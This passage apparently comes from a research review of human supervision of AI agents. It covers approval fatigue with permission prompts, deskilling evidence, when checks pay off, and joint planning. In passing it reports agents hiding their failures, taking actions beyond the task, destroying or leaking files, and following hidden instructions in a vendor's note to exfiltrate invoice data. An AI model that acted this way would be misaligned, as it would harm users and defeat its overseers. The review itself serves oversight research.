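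Jamieson and Skraaning also argue more broadly that, in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, general models of human-automation interaction have shown little ability to predict how operators perform. Balfe et al. give them some support in *Impact of Automation*. They found that, in a complex control environment, perceived workload fell as automation increased, during disruptions as well as normal running. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. Wickens and colleagues themselves regard the question of real workplaces as open.

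Displaying more of what the automation is doing might avoid the trade-off. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that this helped when the automation controlled individual components of a plant. They could not reproduce the benefit when the automation carried out procedures, which is closer to what an agent does. This may still help supervisors of agents, but the control-room results don't establish that.

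### Practice and skill

The most striking support for the premise about skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen, and across 20 randomised trials they raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors perform without AI after using it.

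The researchers used records from four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

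The study was observational, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of them were men, who have more. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not rule out unrecorded differences. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, so the missed growths may have been mostly the less dangerous kind.

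Even if AI caused the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Doctors with decades of practice probably wouldn't forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for the marker on the screen, and searched less actively when it wasn't there. If so, their habits changed, and habits may be easier to restore than lost knowledge. Budzyń and colleagues themselves write of a negative effect on doctors' behaviour.

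By contrast, researchers at a single centre with detection systems in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023 reported that doctors maintained their detection performance and showed no signs of deskilling. They too urged caution, saying that only large, long-term studies could settle the question.

Neither group of doctors was supervising an agent. An endoscopist who uses AI still steers the instrument and examines the bowel herself, so she gets far more practice than a manager who delegates a whole invoice run. Skill loss might therefore be worse among people who supervise agents, but this is a guess. For programmers, the evidence that skill helps with supervision is clearer than the evidence that skill is lost. In the coding experiment described earlier, advanced programmers resolved far more silent defects than beginners did, so any loss of skill would matter. The developers who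 felt distant from code they had not written were describing how little they knew about that code, which is different from becoming worse programmers.

### The claim that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues combine the three premises into a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that supervising agents demands more than people can give. A supervisor has to pursue her own goal, approve actions, judge whether each step is safe and foresee its consequences, while the agent produces material faster than she can read it. She copes by taking shortcuts. Long use of AI also weakens the critical thinking and expertise she would need to do better.

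Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions, which can create a problem that older writing on automation did not cover. If a tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads fluently, and the developer counts her approval as a success, training may favour plans that are easy to skim rather than plans that are sound, giving the next supervisor even less reason to look closely.

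The evidence for these claims differs a good deal in how directly it concerns agents.

| Claim | Main evidence | Does it concern people supervising agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors rely on shortcuts | Interviews with developers | Yes |
| Repeated approvals wear people out | Largely users' own accounts | Yes |
| AI use weakens skill and critical thinking | Studies of chatbots, other AI tools and older automation | Mostly not |
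| Careless approvals teach agents to invite more of them | An argument from how developers train AI systems | Not yet observed |
| Agents sometimes conceal their failures | Tests of agents | It concerns agents, but not the people watching them |

There is direct evidence that supervising agents is hard and that people cut corners, but much less evidence that supervising agents makes people worse at it over time. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, and describe as initial evidence, found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That finding is still several steps from showing that supervising agents makes a finance manager worse at spotting a false account number.

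The slogan also confuses delegating work with supervising it. A manager who delegates the invoices loses practice because she no longer reconciles them by hand, and she would lose it whether or not she supervised the agent. Careful supervision might restore some of that practice, since comparing an invoice with the register was part of her old work. The improvement between rounds in the coding experiment suggests that people can learn by overseeing work with feedback, though it doesn't refute a claim about what happens over months or years.

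Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. This is a good reason to expect supervision to remain difficult, but a weaker one to expect supervisors themselves to decline.

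Their remedies make sense even if the stronger claim is wrong. They propose that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that employers rotate staff between assisted and unassisted work. The finance manager could reconcile ten invoices by hand each month. This would take perhaps an hour and keep her familiar with what each supplier's invoices normally look like.

### Monitoring is tiring

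Watching is itself hard work, so making supervisors do more of it may not be a good way to keep them engaged. In one study, participants took a 40-minute drive in a simulated, partly automated car and had to look out for hazards that the automation might not handle. The researchers varied how predictable the hazards' locations were and how often events occurred. Participants detected hazards less well when the monitoring was more demanding and as the drive went on. They also reported high workload and stress.

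This seems to conflict with the flight simulator experiment, where people who only monitored performed very well. The reason may be that a few gauges are easier to watch than a road. An agent's stream of reasoning, tool calls and screenshots is probably closer to the road in difficulty. If so, freeing a supervisor from her other duties would help for a while, but it would not keep her attentive through a long run.

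Supervisors of coding agents describe the same strain. Mitchell and colleagues quote one user who called the process "stultifying" and another who wrote of having to "babysit the outputs". These individual complaints can't establish how common the experience is. Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks, and shifts for long or high-stakes runs, so that no one has to stay alert throughout.

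Supervisors have limited attention, so the more of it an interface makes them use for watching, the less they have for judging. Whether saving effort reduces engagement therefore depends on which kind of effort the interface saves.

### Task, search and evaluative effort

*Task effort* is the work of doing the job oneself. For the finance manager, this means matching the invoices and entering the payments. *Search effort* is the work of gathering the evidence needed to judge what the agent did. She has to open invoice 137, find the supplier in the register and locate the account number in each. *Evaluative effort* is the work of judging that evidence. She compares the two numbers, sees that they differ and asks why.

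People use agents because they remove task effort, but this often creates search effort. When the manager paid invoices by hand, she had the evidence in front of her, but now that an agent pays them, she has to reconstruct it.

The premises about involvement and skill mostly concern task effort, and give some reason to think that people who stop doing a job become less aware of it and perhaps worse at it. None of the experiments shows that a supervisor judges an account number better because she spent three minutes looking for it. An interface that put the two numbers side by side would save her those minutes and leave the judgement to her. If it showed only a green "matched" label, it would also make the judgement for her, and that is the saving most likely to reduce engagement.

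Search and evaluation overlap somewhat, because deciding what to look for is part of evaluating the work. Most of the failures in the coding experiment occurred at this step. If the designer chooses which evidence to display, the supervisor may consider only the risks the designer thought of. Looking through the register might also teach her things about suppliers that two numbers on a screen would not. Search effort is the safest kind to cut, but some of it may be worth keeping.

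### When a check is worth making

A simple calculation shows why search effort matters so much. A check pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the agent has made an error, *d* is the chance that the check detects the error if there is one, *L* is the loss that detecting it would prevent, and *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose an agent that books travel for a British firm gets 2% of bookings wrong, a check catches half of the errors, and each error costs £300. A check is then worth 0.02 × 0.5 × £300 = £3. If the supervisor's time costs £1 a minute, a four-minute check costs £4, so she is better off skipping it. A two-minute check costs £2 and is worth making.

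Now suppose that three of the four minutes are spent searching for the meeting invitation and the fare conditions, and one is spent comparing them with the booking. If the interface displays the invitation and the conditions beside the booking, the search might take one minute instead of three. Checking 100 bookings would then take £200 worth of the supervisor's time and prevent one £300 error on average, so a supervisor who used to skip the check now has reason to make it. She spends two minutes on each booking instead of none, so reducing the search effort in each check has increased both her total effort and her engagement.

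Saving evaluative effort can instead make checks less effective. Suppose the interface replaces the evidence with the agent's own statement that the booking is correct. Reading the statement takes 15 seconds and costs 25p, but catches only one error in 20. The check is worth 30p, slightly more than it costs, so a supervisor who makes no other check will look at every booking and still miss 95% of the errors.

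By the same rule, a check is worth less as the agent becomes more reliable, if the losses from errors stay the same. Once the travel agent gets only 1% of bookings wrong, a check is worth £1.50, which doesn't justify even the two-minute version. A supervisor who stops checking at this point isn't being complacent. As agents improve, checks must become quicker or catch more errors to remain worth doing, unless people give agents more important work and the losses grow.

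Large losses can justify checking for very rare errors. Suppose one supplier invoice in 5,000 has a fraudulent account number, comparing the number with the register catches nine in ten of these, and a typical payment is as large as the one on invoice 137. Each comparison then prevents an average loss of about €3.30. If the manager's time costs €1 a minute, she should not spend four minutes finding the right register entry, but she should spend ten seconds comparing two numbers already on her screen. With both numbers on screen, checking all 60 payments takes ten minutes instead of four hours.

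### What the rule leaves out

The supervisor doesn't know *p*, and her experience can mislead her about it. An agent that gets 2% of bookings wrong has a 36% chance of getting 50 in a row right. After a run like that, she might easily put the error rate at 0.5%, which would make the check worth 75p and give her a reason to stop checking.

Checking doesn't fully correct this mistake, because an error she misses looks like a success. If her check catches half of the errors and she assumes it catches them all, she will conclude that the agent errs 1% of the time. Her two-minute check would not be worth making at that rate, but it is at the true rate. She needs an independent source of information about errors, such as complaints from travellers or a thorough audit of a small sample.

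The rule also treats each check as separate. But supervisors get tired, so the sixtieth check of the afternoon takes more effort than the first and is probably less likely to catch an error. A check can also be useful even when it finds no error, because it gives the supervisor practice and evidence about the agent's current error rate. A supervisor who decides whether each check is worthwhile on its own will leave out these benefits and check too little.

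The largest omission is that the loss may fall on someone else. If the traveller bears £250 of the £300 and the supervisor's department bears £50, the check is worth £3 to the two combined but only 50p to the department. A supervisor who considers only her own budget will skip it. An employer can narrow this gap by giving supervisors time for checks and not judging them only on speed. The gap is likely to be widest where an agent makes decisions about outsiders. If an agent wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant bears most of the loss, and the recruiter who could have caught the mistake may never hear about it.

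## Permission prompts and why people stop reading them

A permission prompt gives the supervisor a last chance to check an agent's action and prevent a loss. It is also one of the most common safeguards. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found it in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined. But a prompt can collect only an approval, which is an act, usually a click, that lets the agent go ahead. Judgement means forming a view, based on some evidence, about whether the agent should go ahead, and people can approve without judging or judge without approving.

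Suppose the finance manager's agent asks her permission before each of its 60 payments. When it reaches invoice 137, she might check the amount, find it correct and approve, in which case she has used her judgement, but on the wrong thing. Or she might approve because she has already approved forty similar requests. Both approvals would look the same in the log. A refusal wouldn't prove that she used her judgement either, because refusing all 60 requests would stop the fraud along with 59 legitimate payments.

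### How people stop reading

Psychologists call a weakening response to a repeated stimulus *habituation*, and an agent's prompts provide almost ideal conditions for it.

Permission prompts are frequent and look alike. One of the 18 software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

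The requests are also nearly always safe, so reading all 60 would change a manager's answer at most once. If she skips the reading and makes a mistake, she won't find out until the packaging supplier calls.

Reading closely may not help anyway, since the prompt for invoice 137 gives the manager nothing to compare the account number with.

The prompt also interrupts her work on a budget while the agent waits for her answer, and one click lets both of them continue. After enough of these clicks, she recognises the box by its shape and responds before reading it. According to *When information security depends on font size*, people may also be habituated to a warning they have never seen if it resembles familiar notifications. She may therefore give the same click to a request to change the supplier register if it appears in the same box with the same buttons.

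This can happen quickly. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Part of that drop is harmless, since people don't need 15 seconds to reread a message they know. But Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, report that both brain and behavioural responses to repeated warnings weaken, which suggests that people don't simply decide to pay less attention.

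Sometimes people do decide to stop reading, though, because a prompt that leaves out the register's number is rarely worth the time it takes to read. *Approval fatigue*, the usual name for declining care over many prompts, covers this reasoned neglect as well as habituation and tiredness, which need different remedies. Changing how a prompt looks may overcome habituation, but someone who has found that reading prompts is useless needs more informative ones.

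### What users do with their prompts

The largest set of usage figures comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced in August that an automated check would replace most prompts by default. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone is weak evidence that people don't read the prompts, because most of the commands are routine and a careful reader would approve them too. Anthropic contrasts it with the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, of which users reject 39%. Users are therefore willing to push back on the agent, but we can't infer from the contrast how many prompts they approve unread, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does.

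Users' settings are clearer evidence, because many people have chosen to skip some or all prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who have written rules. At some point, 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed.

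People's own accounts are more mixed. Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey in which 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, so their neglect is at least partly selective. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, reports that only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away.

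People who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, about half of whom carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users probably hear more of these stories and face more prompts, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A company that responds to approval fatigue by circulating alarming examples may therefore achieve little.

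The same drift appears when reviewers have much more to read than a one-line request. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared people's early and late reviews of agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers put less effort into comments. The rise persisted after the researchers controlled for calendar time, and approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same period. The agents may have improved, but Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits this pattern better than well-founded trust alone.

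### The experiment with 1,053 testers

None of these figures measures how often people approve something dangerous. To find out, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

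Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic also ran the same commands through its automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers' refusals would have stopped only six commands that the automated check missed, so in this experiment people added almost no protection as a second check.

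Testers also did worse later in sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Unless the command's timing was random, the late group may include a larger share of testers who rushed through their prompts.

The fall looks like habituation, but habituation within the session can't explain most of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. They may have brought the habit from their ordinary work. They may also have wanted to finish the paid task, assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, or read the command without seeing the danger. Showing the same commands to similar testers with nothing else to do would help show whether the original testers didn't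 read the command or didn't understand it.

### What the experiment can show

The rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than 13.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no files or customers to lose, and approving a strange command in someone else's test environment may be quite reasonable. People might take more care with their own work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually encourages care, while a developer at work faces prompts for months with nobody watching.

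Planting only one dangerous command per session was a sensible choice, because real agents rarely propose anything catastrophic and people search less hard for things they rarely find. People catch far more bad requests when such requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task required. In an informal game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players whose only task was approving commands caught about two-thirds of the threats.

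The contrast doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because Yan's prompts were in plain language, her participants had no other work to do, and some of the unwanted actions were mild. For example, 30 of the 34 participants allowed a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. But the three results together make it unlikely that people simply can't judge an agent's requests. The 13.6% applies when a rare danger interrupts someone who is busy with something else, which is also the normal situation for a supervisor.

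The 89% also calls for caution, because the comparison counts only dangerous commands, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. If the vendor reused a small set of commands, the score also rests on fewer independent tests than the number of testers suggests. Anthropic also reported the result while announcing a product change that the result supports. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on the announcement, Willison (2026) readily accepts that constant confirmation doesn't make people safe, but he notes that the check still missed 11% and asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider claims about security. Whether prompts work is a separate question from how the check performs in real sessions, and the experiment's evidence on prompts is hard to dismiss. Even if people working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands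 as the testers did, they would miss nearly half.

### Unread prompts and unreadable prompts

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that had destroyed, corrupted or leaked files or could be made to do so. They traced each report to causes in the model, the surrounding software and the user's review, often finding more than one. User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to make an informed decision.

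We can't tell from these numbers how often prompts fail, because people publish disasters and not the times a prompt prevented one. But they do show that an unread prompt isn't always the user's fault. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the file contains. In another case, a user asked the agent to replace one word in one file, and the agent requested approval for a dense script of several commands. The script's only effect was to change "hello" to "replaced" in that file, and the user could have judged this easily if the prompt had included that description.

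Even an expert may be unable to tell from a command what it will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of `make clean`, which deletes temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its entire history in another because one line in a project file is different. Their system runs each command in an isolated environment, records what it does and gives that record to an approver before making the result permanent. On tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool, the rate of harmful outcomes was 7.8%, compared with at least 35.3% for each of the six existing systems tested. This shows that the record contains information the command lacks, but not that people would read it, because the approver was a language model.

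### Whether better prompts slow habituation

Security researchers have tried to keep people's attention by changing how warnings look. *The Role of User Behaviour in Improving Cyber Security Management*, a review, reports that Anderson et al. tested "polymorphic" warnings, which look different each time they appear, and found that people kept paying attention to them. This is good evidence that a constant appearance contributes to habituation, but weaker evidence that varying the look of permission prompts would keep people reading them, because prompts can appear dozens of times in an afternoon, while security warnings are meant to be exceptional.

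Getting the manager's attention would also solve only part of the problem. A red border on the request for invoice 137 might make her look at the account number, but it wouldn't show her that the register has a different one. And if every prompt looked different, a striking design would no longer signal danger, and she would have to find the amount and the account number in a new place each time.

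Browser warnings are a more encouraging precedent. In the 2000s, most people ignored the warning that a website's security certificate was faulty. Wang and colleagues recount that designers then simplified the language, showed the warning less often and made the safe choice automatic. After that, far more people heeded it. Because these changes came together, we can't tell which of them led more people to heed the warning, or whether simpler wording alone would have been enough.

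Showing people fewer prompts isn't enough by itself to make them block more unwanted actions, at least in a short session. In a second group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that exceeded the task and should have been refused. Participants still blocked only 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no better than the people who saw all 18. Eighteen prompts in about 11 minutes may be too few to cause much fatigue, so the result may not hold over a long working day. But it suggests that people who can't tell whether an action is within the task won't learn to do so from seeing fewer prompts.

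### A better prompt for invoice 137

A typical prompt for the fraudulent payment might look like this:

> **Allow `submit_payment`?**
> invoice: 137, amount: 18400.00, account: …7731
> Allow / Always allow / Deny

It names the action accurately, and nothing in it would make the manager suspicious. A better version would state the effect, show the destination beside something she can compare it with, say whether she can undo the payment, and offer more than yes or no:

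> **Send €18,400 to the packaging supplier today?**
> **Destination:** account ending 7731, copied from invoice 137. The supplier register has an account ending 2046.
> **Can you undo this?** Probably not. After the payment leaves, the bank can only ask for the money back.
> **Options:** Hold this payment and continue with the rest / Open the invoice and the register entry / Approve / Refuse
> **For later payments:** Stop asking when the account matches the register and the amount is under €5,000

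The new version doesn't label the payment as fraud, because suppliers do change banks and the manager still has to decide whether this one has. The software should take both account numbers directly from the documents, not from the agent's description of them. If the agent has wrongly treated the account as verified, its description will repeat the mistake.

The best test of such changes comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The prompt looks fine because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary. In the experiment, 80 volunteers each judged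 12 requests of this general kind, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
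| The same facts, organised around a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first version of the prompt to the last, while approvals of safe requests fell by only six percentage points, so participants were better at telling the two apart and not just more suspicious. Most of the gain came from supplying the missing facts. Organising those facts around the effect may have helped further, but the evidence is uncertain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It made no difference for violations that depended on several steps in sequence, where participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

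For invoice 137, this evidence supports stating the effect and the exact destination. It also gives some reason to add the register's number, which serves the same purpose as the user's instruction in the experiment. There is less evidence for the line about undoing the payment. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing reversibility because practitioners say it affects their decisions, but nobody in the study used a prompt that showed it.

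Li and colleagues tested one alternative, a limited standing permission, which lets people allow an action within a boundary, such as one folder. The software asked again when the agent crossed that boundary. The 16 participants chose a standing permission in 46.3% of decisions when they had these options, compared with 13.3% when the only standing permission covered everything a tool could do. With the limited options, the software handled 41.9% of the agent's actions without asking, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred this version. These results show that people will use narrower permissions if a prompt offers them. The study measured choices and ratings, not how many harmful actions people caught. The option to hold one payment and continue with the rest remains untested.

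None of these experiments shows that a better prompt stays effective. Hossain's participants made 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, and every second request was unsafe, while the finance manager sees one unsafe request in 60, or none for months. Fuller prompts also take more work. At the experiment's median times, 60 decisions would take her about 33 minutes with the best prompt and 16 with the shortest, and participants rated the workload at 43 out of 100 for the best prompt and 27 for the shortest. If 59 of her prompts show two matching account numbers, she may stop comparing them well before invoice 137. The standing permission for payments that match the register could help her more than any wording, because she would get far fewer prompts and still see the one with two different numbers.

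## Engaging people in the plan before the agent starts

Before the agent pays anyone, the manager could grant the standing permission for payments that match the register. She could do this during joint planning, or co-planning, in which the agent proposes a list of steps and she edits, rejects or accepts it before the agent starts work. The 39% rejection rate among Claude Code users suggests that people do object to plans, but it is less clear whether their objections catch the errors that matter.

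### How joint planning works

If a request is unclear, the agent in Magentic-UI asks a question before it drafts the plan. The user can then edit the steps herself, ask for a change by message, or have the agent draft the plan again. During the run, a coordinating program keeps checking whether the plan still works. If it doesn't, the program drafts a new one and asks for her approval. Replanning can be common. When Mozannar and colleagues let the agent work alone on a set of browser puzzles, it replanned in 53% of them.

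*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a document editor for scientists that mixes planning with the work itself. The user highlights a question in her notes and chooses one of several plans. She can assign each step to the agent or to herself, for example by letting the agent search for papers and comparing them herself. She can also pause after any step, correct its output and change the steps that follow. If her change makes the later steps incoherent, the editor replaces them automatically.

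Neither Magentic-UI nor Cocoa makes changes to the plan as clear as some users would like. Three of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI wanted the changes to be more visible, and three found it excessive to request a change and then approve it. Some Cocoa users wanted to keep the steps that the software had replaced. Waypoint, a newer tool for reviewing coding agents' plans, highlights the user's edits and saves each round of review as a separate version. Its designers, Felder, Cena and Chen (*Waypoint*, 2026), recommend asking for approval again whenever the scope, assumptions or evidence behind a plan change.

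The most dangerous change for the finance manager would be one that loosens something she had approved. Suppose the supplier register goes offline and the agent switches to the account numbers on the invoices. She could easily miss this in a newly written plan, but it would be hard to overlook if the change from "register" to "invoice" were marked.

### The case for planning first

Mozannar and colleagues argue that if the user puts effort into planning with the agent at the start, she should have less to do later and the task should be more likely to succeed. A misunderstanding is easy to fix before the agent has worked from it for hours. The user may also know things the agent doesn't. In their example, someone who wants a charger for a Surface laptop knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells it, and changes a plan that would have sent the agent to Amazon. Some users are also better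 planners than the agent, and a user who knows the plan can watch the agent less closely.

On this view, the manager would replace 60 interruptions with ten minutes of concentrated thought, while the payment terms, supplier disputes and the company's cash position were fresh in her mind.

The argument for watching less closely is the weakest because it depends on the agent keeping to the plan. If the agent departs from the plan, the manager will be paying less attention when more is needed. Developers who checked the plan instead of the work were already taking this risk.

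### Plan-Then-Execute

The largest direct test is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people recruited online supervised an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation. Three of the agent's initial plans were good and three were flawed. One group could edit the plans, a second could correct or override each action during execution, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

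After seeing or editing each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues considered trust well calibrated if the participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted any other plan. Every group was right about half the time. People were right about 75% to 97% of the time on tasks where the agent's plan was good, but only 3% to 27% where it was flawed. Someone who trusted every plan without reading it would have done about as well overall, since half of the original plans were good.

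The measure is somewhat harsh. The plan for paying a credit card bill scored three out of five, so anyone who trusted it was counted as wrong, even though the agent completed that task correctly 78% of the time without help. But people also trusted the currency plan, which combined two transactions in one step and never worked unless someone edited it. He et al. suspect that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look sound. Being able to edit the plans didn't make people better at judging which ones to trust.

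The effects on performance were mixed.

| Task | Quality of the agent's plan (out of 5) | Correct results: no involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
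| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Most of these differences could be due to chance, but involvement in planning clearly helped with the currency task and made the alarm task worse, and involvement in execution clearly helped with the trip. The trip plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only someone involved in the execution could correct it.

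Participants often made good plans worse. They deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times, so they may have cut details that the agent needed. Some complained that the plans were too detailed. Editing also raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and left people less confident in the plan. Involving people in execution didn't make their trust better calibrated either, though He and colleagues judge that it helped performance more consistently than involving them in planning did.

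The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old, and current agents would write better plans and make fewer mistakes carrying them out. That wouldn't necessarily make editing safer, because people would have more good plans to spoil. The participants were also handling someone else's errands, for a bonus of five pence per good plan or correct result. The finance manager knows her own suppliers, and joint planning is supposed to draw on that knowledge.

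### Simulated users and real users

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI with language models simulating the user. On 162 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose AI assistants, the agent answered 30.3% correctly when it worked alone. It answered 51.9% correctly with a simulated user that had extra information about each question, including a person's plan for solving it, and 42.6% with one that had no extra information but used a stronger model.

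These gains show that good advice helps the agent, but not that people give good advice. The simulated users were language models, which don't skim a plan because they're short of time. The gains also can't be credited to planning alone, because the simulated users could help when the agent got stuck and supplied an answer when it had none. The better-informed one supplied an answer in 18% of tasks.

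The 12 real users spent an hour with Magentic-UI, ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. They often edited plans to add their own preferences, and found this easy. Four said the agent followed plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it had ignored their changes. One admitted to being lenient with plans because they didn't know exactly what the system could do. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which appears to analyze the same sessions, reports that participants missed small but important errors in the execution.

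In Cocoa's evaluation, sixteen researchers worked on questions from their own projects, once with Cocoa and once with a chatbot that had the same agent and search tools. They rated Cocoa as easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chatbot. Ratings for ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly. The researchers spent 34% of the session passively reading output with Cocoa, compared with 54% with the chatbot, and they spent a larger share of the session correcting results with Cocoa. They still left about two-thirds of the plan steps as the agent had written them.

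Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa for a week. In the lab, most had given nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because they were short of time. Over the week they kept more steps for themselves, such as reading papers closely and working out what was new in their own ideas. This is a good sign for engagement, but Feng and colleagues did not measure whether anyone caught more errors. The chatbot had no editable plan, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of correcting results along the way.

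### What a better plan format changes

Felder and colleagues began Waypoint by interviewing ten software practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans, limited their reading time or moved on without reading them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line, which is sensible if the code is easy to undo. The same habit would work badly for the finance manager, because she can't reliably undo a payment.

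Waypoint separates the points a reviewer should judge from the details that only the agent needs. It lists the plan's assumptions with the evidence for each, and its main decisions with the alternatives the agent rejected. Each phase ends with criteria for deciding whether the work is complete. In the experiment, 16 developers each planned two new features for a bookmarking program, one with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

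Review and revision, including the time the agent spent revising, took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 with the ordinary mode. With Waypoint, developers made more requests about tests and evidence (20 compared with 6) and about what the software should do (15 compared with 7), but fewer about how the plan was presented. They also felt more ready to let the agent proceed, though that isn't evidence of better judgement. They scored no better on a short comprehension quiz, but only one of its three questions concerned the plan itself, so it could easily have missed an improvement.

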